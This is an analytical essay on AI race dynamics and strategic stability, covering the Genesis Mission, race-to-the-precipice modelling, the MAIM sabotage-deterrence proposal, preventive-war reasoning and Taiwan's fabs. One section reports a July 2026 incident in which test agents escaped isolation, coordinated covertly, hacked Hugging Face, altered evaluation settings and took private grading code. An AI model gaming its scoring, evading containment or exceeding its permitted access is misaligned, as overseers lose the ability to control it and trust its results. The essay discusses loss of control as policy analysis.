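The Genesis Mission is a research programme, not a Manhattan Project for AGI. Nobody has told the participants to build AGI before China does, and the leading AI companies have neither merged nor moved to a secure site. By October there were 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Even if they shared the whole $5 billion equally, each would get about $17 million. The original Manhattan Project had one goal and cost more than $30 billion in today's money.

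Genesis has a military side. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists national security as one of the mission's three fields, and some of the department's laboratories design nuclear weapons. There is also a dispute over whether Genesis is displacing other science, as VHSIC displaced other Pentagon research on silicon. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that the mission's head, Darío Gil, denied diverting research funds to it.

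The name may matter more abroad than the budget, because a Chinese official who reads only the headlines could easily conclude that the race has begun. American officials have compared the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, and Huxiu calls it the Manhattan of the AI age in its headline. The department now describes the work as "Super Intelligence" for science, following the September order that renamed AI.

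The AGI steering committee that Congress ordered the Pentagon to form resembles the Commission's proposal even less, because a committee can recommend a crash programme but does not buy data centres or employ the people who train models.

### The case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes a race but sets out the four premises behind the argument for one. They are that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first will gain a decisive advantage, large enough to dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who controls it first, and that some rival is already racing or soon will be. Anyone who accepts all four has a powerful reason to race, because if China will build AGI whatever the United States does, American restraint can't prevent the danger and only determines who controls the result.

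Aschenbrenner also argues from safety, writing elsewhere in Situational Awareness that democracies need a "healthy lead" to have any margin for error. A country two years ahead could spend six months checking a doubtful model, but one two weeks ahead could not. Safety researchers may also need the most capable models, both to study and to help with their work, in which case slowing AI down would slow their research too.

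Another consideration is the values of whoever builds AGI first. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Even people who don't think the American government is especially virtuous can agree if they prefer governments that voters can remove.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how a race to build AI affects safety. Each of *n* teams has a random skill level *c* between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s*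 and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. All the teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win, so the cut brings a gain of *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut makes disaster more likely by *ε*, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

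*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*ne*)

Safety can't exceed 1, so the teams choose the smaller of 1 and *μ*/(*ne*). The chance of disaster is 1 minus that.

If the teams can see each other's skill, the most skilled team always wins, and it takes precautions only as far as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Averaging over all possible leads gives the last column below, with *μ* at 1 throughout.

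| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster, skills unknown | Chance of disaster, skills known to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

The model partly supports Aschenbrenner. A bigger lead increases safety, and merging five American and Chinese developers into two national projects would cut the risk of disaster from 80 to 50 per cent if enmity stayed at 1. But enmity probably would not stay the same. When skills are unknown, the risk depends on the number of competitors, *n*, multiplied by their enmity, *e*. Five companies that only mildly dislike losing to each other, with *e* at 0.3, run a 33 per cent risk, while two states that regard defeat as ruin, with *e* at 1, run a 50 per cent risk. A Manhattan Project would reduce the number of competitors but give those that remained more to fear from each other.

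These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure *μ* or *e*. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that real teams would differ in their enmity, have only rough information and adjust their precautions over time. The model also leaves out spying, sabotage and war, and its teams can't share safety research, sign an agreement or drop out. It assumes that there is only one winner and that a winner who takes every precaution runs no risk, which no AI developer can guarantee.

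### Ways for the winner to lose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take the racers' premises as given and argue that those premises are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would let the United States disarm China's nuclear forces, Chinese leaders would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles, in the hope of keeping the war small. (A later proposal, known as MAIM, would turn the threat of sabotage into a standing form of deterrence.)

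Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid that danger. First, China might not understand what was coming, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. Second, Washington might hide the project, but the data centres would be enormous, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Third, China might hold back because it still expected to win, but then the race would be close, and the United States would not have the comfortable lead that was supposed to allow for safety.

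Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives, and they would hesitate to bomb a nuclear power over its use of computers. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and leaders might take that risk again if they could see a rival's AI improving itself week by week. Advocates of racing can't rely much on China's leaders being slow to notice the threat, because the case for racing assumes that they already see it.

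The second problem for the winner is loss of control. A lead gives a decisive advantage only if AI improves very suddenly, because otherwise rivals have time to catch up or interfere. Control is also hardest when improvement is sudden, since methods that worked on one model may fail on a far stronger one and engineers would have no time to invent others. If progress is gradual, control is easier, but rivals can also catch up more easily, so there is less reason to race. This argument holds regardless of how likely loss of control is in general.

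Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that racers face several separate catastrophes, including AI that escapes control, a group that seizes power with obedient AI, preventive war, a series of social shocks and a slow transfer of decisions to machines. Doubting one of these gives little reason to doubt the rest. If each of these five had a 3 per cent chance of happening without a race and 5 per cent with one, and all were independent, the chance of at least one would rise from 14 to 23 per cent. These invented figures show how small increases add up. A defender of racing could reply that the comparison should include the danger of losing to a dictatorship, which might be larger than nine percentage points.

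The argument from values also has a problem at home. A system that could overpower China's armed forces could also overpower anyone in the United States who opposed its controllers. Aschenbrenner answers that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, and that the constitution, the courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have prevented this for more than two centuries. That defence depends on the military still needing people who can refuse orders. Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence would need principles that override its operators' instructions, as a good soldier has. It is hard to imagine the Pentagon paying for such a system, because its case against Anthropic rested partly on the fear that the company might design a model to refuse military tasks.

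Rendall and colleagues also mention the simpler risk that the United States might start a race, lose it, and end up at a rival's mercy.

### Would either side hold back if the other did?

Supporters of racing usually see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. The table shows one state's payoffs, with numbers from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum for the prisoner's dilemma and from Katzke and Futerman for the trust dilemma.

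| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust makes restraint worthwhile. In the trust dilemma, let *p* be the chance that the other state holds back. Restraint is the better choice when

10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

which is true whenever *p* is more than one in nine. On these numbers a state could tolerate very poor inspections. The result depends heavily on the 10, though. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, a state would need to think it more likely than not that its rival was holding back.

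The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what a state gets by racing alone. An official who thinks the United States could win without a war and keep control of the AGI will see a prisoner's dilemma. The Commission probably saw one, since its recommendation mentions neither war nor loss of control. Katzke and Futerman rank racing alone far below mutual restraint because they expect it to lead to war, loss of control or dictatorship.

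Their hopes for inspection look weaker now than in 2024. They expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from ordinary AI, but commercial data centres now train the most general models, so inspectors cannot tell from a building's size what its owner is trying to make. They also concede that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would make a project harder to spot.

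### Kreps and Brundage on speed

Kreps thinks a faster, more open approach to AGI might be safer because it would shorten the period in which states have to guess at each other's progress. AGI might then help keep the peace by predicting how a blockade or sanctions would look to the other side, especially if rival governments ran their simulations in compatible ways.

Kreps's historical example is the early nuclear age, when deep uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. But all of those crises came after the atomic bomb existed, so its arrival did not resolve the uncertainty. Satellites, hotlines and arms talks did more to reduce it, and states could have had those no matter how quickly they developed the weapons.

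Brundage's evidence is more recent. Outside experts used to get months to examine some models before release, but by 2025 they got days or weeks. Under their safety policies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind might each relax their safeguards if competitors did. RAND researchers judged that the companies were years away from reliably keeping out the best state hackers. Brundage accepts that testing is shorter partly because testers have become more practised, but models with known faults were still released, including a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users too much.

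The two also disagree about timing. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a very long period of uncertainty. Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then has been closer to Brundage's forecast. If the uncertain period will be short anyway, there is less to gain by hurrying through it.

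Armstrong and colleagues' model complicates Kreps's case for transparency. With two teams and *e* at 0.5, letting each team see the other's skill raises the risk of disaster from zero to 42 per cent, because a team that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions. Kreps is concerned with wars that start from misjudgement, which the model leaves out, so both could be right. Governments could reduce the conflict between preventing misjudgement and maintaining precautions by sharing safety methods and warning of dangerous tests, without publishing exactly how far ahead they are.

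### Is China racing to AGI?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, partly because they see neither the secrecy nor the control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

China's conduct over chips fits this view. Beijing limited imports of H200 chips to protect Huawei, whereas a government that put AGI above everything else would have bought as many as Washington allowed. Chinese companies also publish some of their best models for anyone to download, which is hard to reconcile with pursuing a decisive advantage. By the same standard, the United States is not racing consistently either, since it approved the H200 sales.

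Some evidence points the other way. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Beijing's proposed export controls of October 2026 cover some AI models and agents, and may be an early step towards the secrecy that was missing before. A secret programme could also exist without leaving public signs, as the Manhattan Project did. But a secret project on the American scale would be hard to supply with chips, because China probably had less than a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, spread among several companies.

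The fourth premise of the case for racing is doubtful, but the United States could make it true by starting a crash programme. That would give Chinese leaders a stronger reason to start their own than any they have had so far.

### Who gains from the story of a race

Companies that want money or lighter regulation can cite a foreign rival to argue for it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI argued against some copyright rules by saying they would hurt the United States in its race with China. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, calling in August 2026 for measures that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". The Commission's plan would have sent public money to the leading AI, cloud and data-centre firms. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who defended the plan to Reuters, was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which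 sells software to the Pentagon.

DARPA used Japan in the same way in the 1980s, but a warning can be true even when the speaker benefits from it. The industry's interests also conflict. Nvidia would rather sell to China than treat it as an enemy. Anthropic's chief executive wants democracies to stay ahead, but the company gave up Pentagon business rather than drop its two limits. Few chief executives would welcome the merger that Aschenbrenner predicts, because they would lose control of the most valuable decisions. Most AI companies would do best under a government that worries enough about China to subsidise them and leave them alone, but not enough to take over.

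AI companies' self-interest is a reason to discount what they say about China and to look for evidence from people who don't sell AI. There is little public evidence from outside the industry that China has a crash programme to build AGI.

### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers on 19 July, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

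Rendall and colleagues cite the METR investigation as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules when it helps them earn a reward. The agents' skill at hacking was expected, since that was their task, but they also left the test, which they were not supposed to do. Nothing in METR's account suggests that they wanted power for its own sake, and they were far from superintelligent. But an experienced company tried and failed to contain them, and they cooperated on a large scale even though the test was designed to keep them apart. It is hard to be confident that the same methods would contain a much more capable system.

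Aschenbrenner could reply that this is why the work belongs on a guarded government site with no internet connection. Better isolation would probably help, but the people running such a site would also be under pressure, since the Pentagon's AI strategy already puts speed ahead of perfect alignment.

A classified AGI programme would have no outside evaluator such as METR and very little to fear from state lawsuits. The world learned about the July break-in because the victim was another company and an outside evaluator could investigate, and California later sued OpenAI over its safeguards. If a classified programme's agents escaped into a Chinese network, officials in Beijing would have to decide, probably within hours, whether it was an accident or an attack.

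## The proposal to deter an AI race by threatening sabotage

Katzke and Futerman think the risk that rivals would attack an AGI project is a reason not to start one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using that risk to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because each could destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Under MAIM, a state would not make a bid for AI dominance because it expected its rivals to wreck the project.

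A rival's superintelligence could threaten a state whether or not the rival controlled it. The rival might use it to invent weapons that nobody else could match, perhaps including some that overcame nuclear deterrents, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Promises would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, point out that an American assurance of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) says foreign governments might fear "trampling", in which the United States would use such an advantage to undermine their countries' survival.

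All this assumes that one state can get far ahead. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, because China is probably only months behind the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of months could be enough if AI took over AI research entirely, since thousands of artificial researchers might make that lead overwhelming. They most want to deter this process, which they call an "intelligence recursion".

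### The steps from spying to war

MAIM relies on an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe responses. A state starts with mild ones, partly to give its rival a chance to back down and partly because it can't be sure that anything harsher is necessary.

| Step | What the attacker might do | Why it might not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Steal plans and follow the rival's progress | It stops nothing by itself |
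| Covert sabotage | Corrupt a training run, cut cables or damage a grid connection | Engineers can make repairs or go back to a saved copy of the model |
| Open cyberattack | Disable many computers at once | Operators can switch machines off before the damage spreads |
| Physical attack | Destroy data centres or power stations | A large country has many sites and may retaliate |
| Wider hostilities | Attack targets unconnected with AI | The attacker may start the war it hoped to avoid |

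Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds the assassination of leading researchers. The most extreme possibility it lists is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would ruin electronics across the country.

The ladder could easily lead to war by mistake, so Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to explain which AI projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They also want governments to keep discussing where the limits are, accept inspections so that they rely less on spies, and avoid protecting data centres so heavily that a rival thinks they are preparing to race. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, away from essential military and civilian systems, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

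### When a state would strike first

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to do worse by fighting later. Karl Mueller, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, cites Japan in 1941 as a case where strategic desperation led to a disastrous war. He thinks Chinese leaders might feel much the same desperation if they expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

Let *p* be the chance that a rival will gain a decisive advantage if nobody interferes, and *L* the loss that the state would then suffer. Let *C* be the expected cost of striking, including the risk of a larger war. If a strike were certain to work, the state would do better to strike whenever

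*pL* > *C*

Suppose, for illustration, that *L* is 100 and *C* is 30. A state that thinks its rival has a 20 per cent chance of success expects to lose 20 by waiting, which is less than *C*, so it waits. If a new intelligence report raises the estimate to 40 per cent, the expected loss rises to 40 and the state strikes, even though the rival may have done nothing new.

Strikes can fail, though. If a strike works with probability *s*, the condition becomes

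*spL* > *C*

At 40 per cent, the state should now strike only if the attack has a better than 75 per cent chance of working. But a cyberattack that loses the state 0.5 is worth trying even with a 5 per cent chance of success against a rival whose own chance is 20 per cent, because it prevents an expected loss of 1. Mueller also argues that good defences don't deter an attacker who loses almost nothing by trying. Sabotage of this kind is therefore much more likely than missile strikes.

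Uncertainty can encourage either patience or haste. Suppose the 40 per cent means that the state doesn't know which of two situations it is in. Either the rival will succeed unless somebody stops it, or it is nowhere near success. If spies will find out within six months, and a strike certain to work will still be possible then, the state should wait. It would pay 30 only in the bad case, an expected cost of 12. If there is a chance *q* that the rival succeeds before the spies report, the expected cost of waiting is

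0.4 × [30(1 − *q*) + 100*q*]

This exceeds 30, the cost of striking at once, when *q* is above about 64 per cent. A state that can watch slow progress therefore has good reason to wait, but one that expects to learn the truth too late has reason to attack on weak evidence.

The spies may also be wrong. If a government reviews its estimate every three months, and each time has a 4 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it should strike, it has a 56 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in five years. If two governments watch each other this way, the chance of at least one false alarm between them is 80 per cent. These figures treat the errors as independent, and a sensible government would check an alarm before acting on it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr quotes a warning that he, Mueller and Iskander Rehman, all of RAND, gave earlier about "a hair-trigger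 balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. States would spy on each other, misjudge each other and consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. That is a fair answer to critics who compare MAIM with a world where nobody would consider an attack. But a government that announces a doctrine of sabotage also trains people for it, prepares the attacks and gives its rival a reason to do the same, which could make a strike much more likely.

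### Seeing the danger and drawing a line

The most detailed criticism comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that regards superintelligence as extremely dangerous. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 that countries agree to halt frontier AI development and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, therefore argues that this particular threat would not work, rather than objecting to force in principle.

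He sets seven conditions for deterrence. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line. Other states must have explained that line clearly and be able to observe when it is crossed. The state making the threat must have both the means and the will to carry it out. The punishment must outweigh the gain, and the other side must care about what it stands to gain or lose.

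The main difficulty with MAIM is its red line. The proposed line is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. This would be harder to detect than a nuclear test, which seismometers around the world record. Satellites can show a large data centre, but not what its computers are doing. Abecassis objects that the same model on the same chips could switch from ordinary programming to such research, perhaps too quickly for anyone to respond. Progress would also come in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Even the developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do, and they can improve a model considerably after training it.

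Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts allow months or years between a recursion and superintelligence, which would be enough time to interfere. They may be right about the time, but the line they proposed looks less clear in December 2026 than it did then. AI already writes most of the leading companies' code, so research may become fully automated gradually, as the remaining researchers have less and less to do, without any event for a spy to report.

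They also say that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Delaney gives the similar example of Russian pilots flying near NATO territory, who don't know exactly what would get them shot down. These comparisons show that vague threats can work, but in both cases the side making the threat would soon notice a power outage or an aircraft on radar. A vague threat is much weaker when the forbidden act may go unnoticed.

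Inspections could help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain them. Abecassis considers this circular, since a state needs to see inside a project to threaten it credibly. A state could avoid this problem by threatening power stations or other targets outside AI until its rival let inspectors in, but that would be blackmail, which states have strong reasons to resist.

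### Would sabotage stop a project?

Developers track a model's performance closely during training and save copies as they go, so an attacker who corrupts a training run may set them back only days or weeks. Destroying the hardware would do more harm. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges for enriching uranium. According to Abecassis, it probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an AI project with ten months of computing left lost 11 per cent of its chips, it would finish about five weeks late.

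Abecassis has also taken part in tabletop exercises in which players act as the American and Chinese governments. The players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides. He had not yet seen a game in which sabotage, or even missile strikes, stopped AI development. A few games with invented rules are weak evidence, as he admits, but their results fit what happened to Iran's centrifuges.

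Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are more fragile than this. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of AI hardware for months or years. Delaney adds that a saboteur could hide malicious code in a model, or merely claim to have done so, which might make an army afraid to use it. Making the claim would take very little effort, and the developer might never be able to disprove it.

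On 1 March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Amazon said that drones had directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that one had landed near a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region went offline.

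Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain attack was meant to establish the data centres' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. According to a later Fortune article (2026), the US military does use Amazon's cloud, including to run Claude for some intelligence tasks, but it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected that work. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that others will follow Iran's example, because a data centre that serves both soldiers and civilians can be a sensible military target.

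The strikes show that cheap drones can shut down expensive computing, but they support MAIM only slightly. Iran was already at war, its targets were a short flight away, and it was not trying to stop anyone from training a model. Attacking data centres in Virginia or Texas would be far harder. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

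Hendrycks and his co-authors present MAIM mainly as deterrence by denial, which works by convincing a rival that its project will fail. But if sabotage can only set the project back a few months, a state that might gain world dominance would probably put up with the delay. To stop that state, others would have to turn to deterrence by punishment and threaten to harm things it values more than the project, which is much closer to threatening war.

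Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raise the related objection that a state has little reason to give up its project, since it loses the project whether it gives up or is sabotaged. This goes too far, because a state that stays below the red line can keep its commercial AI, while an attack might destroy the data centres that provide it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat would be useful even against a government determined to race, because that government would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

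### Attribution and retaliation

Under MAD, the victim must know who attacked it and be able to strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM needs neither, because a project that keeps failing is a poor investment whoever is causing the failures. That is true of denial, but they also want to use early, limited attacks on the escalation ladder to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. The warning fails if the rival's engineers think a crash was a software bug or blame a different country. But if the attacker identifies itself, the victim knows whom to retaliate against.

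Mueller considers identifying the attacker one of the hardest problems in deterring such attacks. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a hacker or a hired criminal might hope to stay hidden. Rendall and colleagues warn that secret attacks could also leave both sides expecting to win a confrontation, because the victim might not know that hackers had already compromised its systems.

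The threat of retaliation in kind would not deter a state that was losing the race. Mueller compares such a state to a chess player who would gladly give up a rook to take an opponent's queen. If China lost its best AI project and the United States lost a much better one, China might consider itself better off. The United States would therefore have to threaten more than Chinese AI. But it would hesitate to carry out such a large threat over one ruined training run, and Chinese leaders would know that.

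The legal case for MAIM is also weak. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM "preemption", describe a bid for total dominance as a possible act of war, and compare sabotage with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Mueller distinguishes pre-emption, which forestalls an attack that an enemy is about to make, from prevention, which removes a danger that might come later. Pre-emptive war may be legal, but preventive war usually isn't. Because training a model is not an attack, most of the sabotage MAIM threatens would count as prevention. Iran's reaction is also a poor guide to how China or the United States would react, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

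### Would AGI end mutual nuclear vulnerability?

James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AGI could not disarm a nuclear power. The winner of the race would need either to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons before they were launched or to stop nearly all of them from arriving. If AGI could do this, losing the race might mean ruin, and a desperate attack would make some sense.

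A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same time, and nobody can rehearse it. In a hypothetical strike on 200 targets, if each attack independently has a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance that all succeed is about 13 per cent. Raising that to 90 per cent would require a success rate of about 99.95 per cent at each target. A single flaw in the command system could disable many weapons at once, so cyberattack is the most serious challenge to this reasoning. Fearon answers that states can isolate their nuclear systems from outside networks more strictly, send codes on paper, and recover from an attack that only interrupts communications.

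Defence is harder still, because an opponent could use decoys, missiles that change course at random, or underwater drones. It could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the country the way traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon admits having no answer if AI could control the minds of a country's leaders, but suggests that the country might then have more serious problems than nuclear weapons.

North Korea shows that mutual vulnerability can protect a much weaker state. It has about 7 per cent of the American population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon likens a conflict between nuclear powers more to an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, than to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. AGI might make a country far richer and its army far better without letting it safely invade a nuclear power.

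A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes it easier to see what is in dispute. Let *π* be the chance that a nuclear first strike prevents retaliation, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of mounting the strike. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

[*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / *π*

With *D* at 100 and *I* at 10, the prize would have to be worth 120 if *π* were a half, but 1,000 if it were a tenth. The threat of retaliation keeps *π* low and the expected harm to an attacker high. The paper argues that no such threat restrains a race to AGI, because the winner would dominate the loser in every field and the loser could not retaliate. That follows only if the winner's dominance extends to nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, the loser still has its missiles, and *L*, its loss from waiting, is much smaller than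 the advocates of MAIM suppose.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that anybody can know this. They cite the political scientists Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who think superintelligence would have the powers people ascribe to gods, and they compare speculation about disarming strikes to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty about the distant future, but it doesn't help a government decide what to do, because neither sabotage nor racing would be reliable protection if an AI could do anything. Fearon's argument is stronger for the years in which people still have to build the sensors, missiles and factories that an AI designs.

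Mueller's warning about false fears applies even if Fearon is right. A president who wrongly expects to lose the country's nuclear deterrent will set *L* to 100 in the calculation and may attack. Mueller therefore advises whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. The White House did nearly the opposite when it renamed AI "super intelligence".

Mueller does not think war is likely, however. China might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it could and concentrate on using the technology better. Its leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Governments have avoided most of the wars they had reasons to fight, particularly large ones that would do obvious harm. Small, deniable attacks are harder to deter, and one of them could start a larger conflict.

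### Should data centres be exposed or protected?

Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. MAD deterred war because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, and each protected its weapons to keep it that way. MAIM depends on both sides being able to strike first, so each has to leave its data centres exposed. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might even oppose the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could keep monitoring AI projects and would not need to resort to missiles. But weak security would also make it easier for criminals and terrorists to steal models, which *Superintelligence Strategy* is meant to prevent.

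Mazarr proposes the reverse, called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would improve its intelligence gathering, keep up with the other's progress, and disperse and protect its data centres so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making American AI more resilient in order to deter attack.

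The choice between resilience and threatened sabotage depends heavily on how AI develops. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country could take over, and thinks accidents and terrorism are the more pressing dangers. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was the kind of accident he has in mind. If he is right about the pace, protected data centres and a promise of restraint are clearly better than a standing threat of sabotage. But if AI systems that improve themselves could reach superintelligence within months, that protection would shelter the project that other countries most needed to stop. Resilience also does not slow a race, and Mazarr's advice to keep up with China would help continue it.

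Delaney has tried to estimate the chance that sabotage will in fact hold AI back, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- There is a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months.
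- If it does, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 per cent. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and moving each by ten percentage points would put the result between 15 and 39 per cent. The last two steps matter most for safety. On Delaney's figures, there is a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down.

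### Taiwan's fabs as a shield or a target

A war over Taiwan could slow AI more than any cyberattack, because Taiwan does most of the world's leading-edge chipmaking. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Mueller points out that either side in such a war might also attack the other's AI industry to weaken its opponent or force a settlement, even if the war began for reasons unrelated to AI.

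Some people think the fabs protect Taiwan. China's electronics industry needs their chips, and China would gain little by capturing the fabs, because they depend on foreign machines, spare parts, chemicals and software that other countries would stop supplying. Many of the engineers might leave too. This argument for a "silicon shield" is plausible but hard to test. The two sides had already avoided a full-scale war for decades before TSMC opened in 1987, so something other than chips can keep the peace.

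Taiwan's chip fabs could also become a target. A Chinese government that expected to lose the race to AGI could destroy or blockade them without attacking American territory. That might seem less risky than bombing data centres in Texas, although the United States might still fight. Fearon guesses that AI will help defenders more than attackers in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground, or about 100 miles of sea in Taiwan's case. If so, Taiwan would be harder to conquer, but its fabs would still be vulnerable to missiles.

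Destroying the fabs, however, would be a slow way to stop an AGI project. Existing data centres would keep running, and a developer on the verge of superintelligence might not need any more chips. The attack would make sense only years in advance, when the evidence of danger was weakest. Abecassis's suggestion to move the red line back to advanced chipmaking or to large concentrations of computing power has the same problem. Outsiders can watch a fab much more easily than a training run, but a red line at chipmaking would apply to Taiwan's fabs.

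The United States would lose more new chips than China. Intel, Samsung and TSMC's Arizona plants could replace only a small part of Taiwan's output, so American AI companies would have to make do for years with roughly the chips they had. China would lose the Nvidia chips it buys or smuggles, which TSMC also makes, but SMIC could keep producing for Huawei as long as its foreign machines lasted. If, for illustration, Nvidia made 5 million AI chips a year and lost nine-tenths of them, it would be left with 500,000, not far above the 390,000 H200-equivalents that Huawei may produce in 2026.

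China would still start with much less compute, so losing the fabs would preserve the American lead for some years while making it much harder to extend. That would appeal to Beijing only if it expected the gap to grow quickly, and even then the economic damage and the risk of nuclear war would probably outweigh the benefit.

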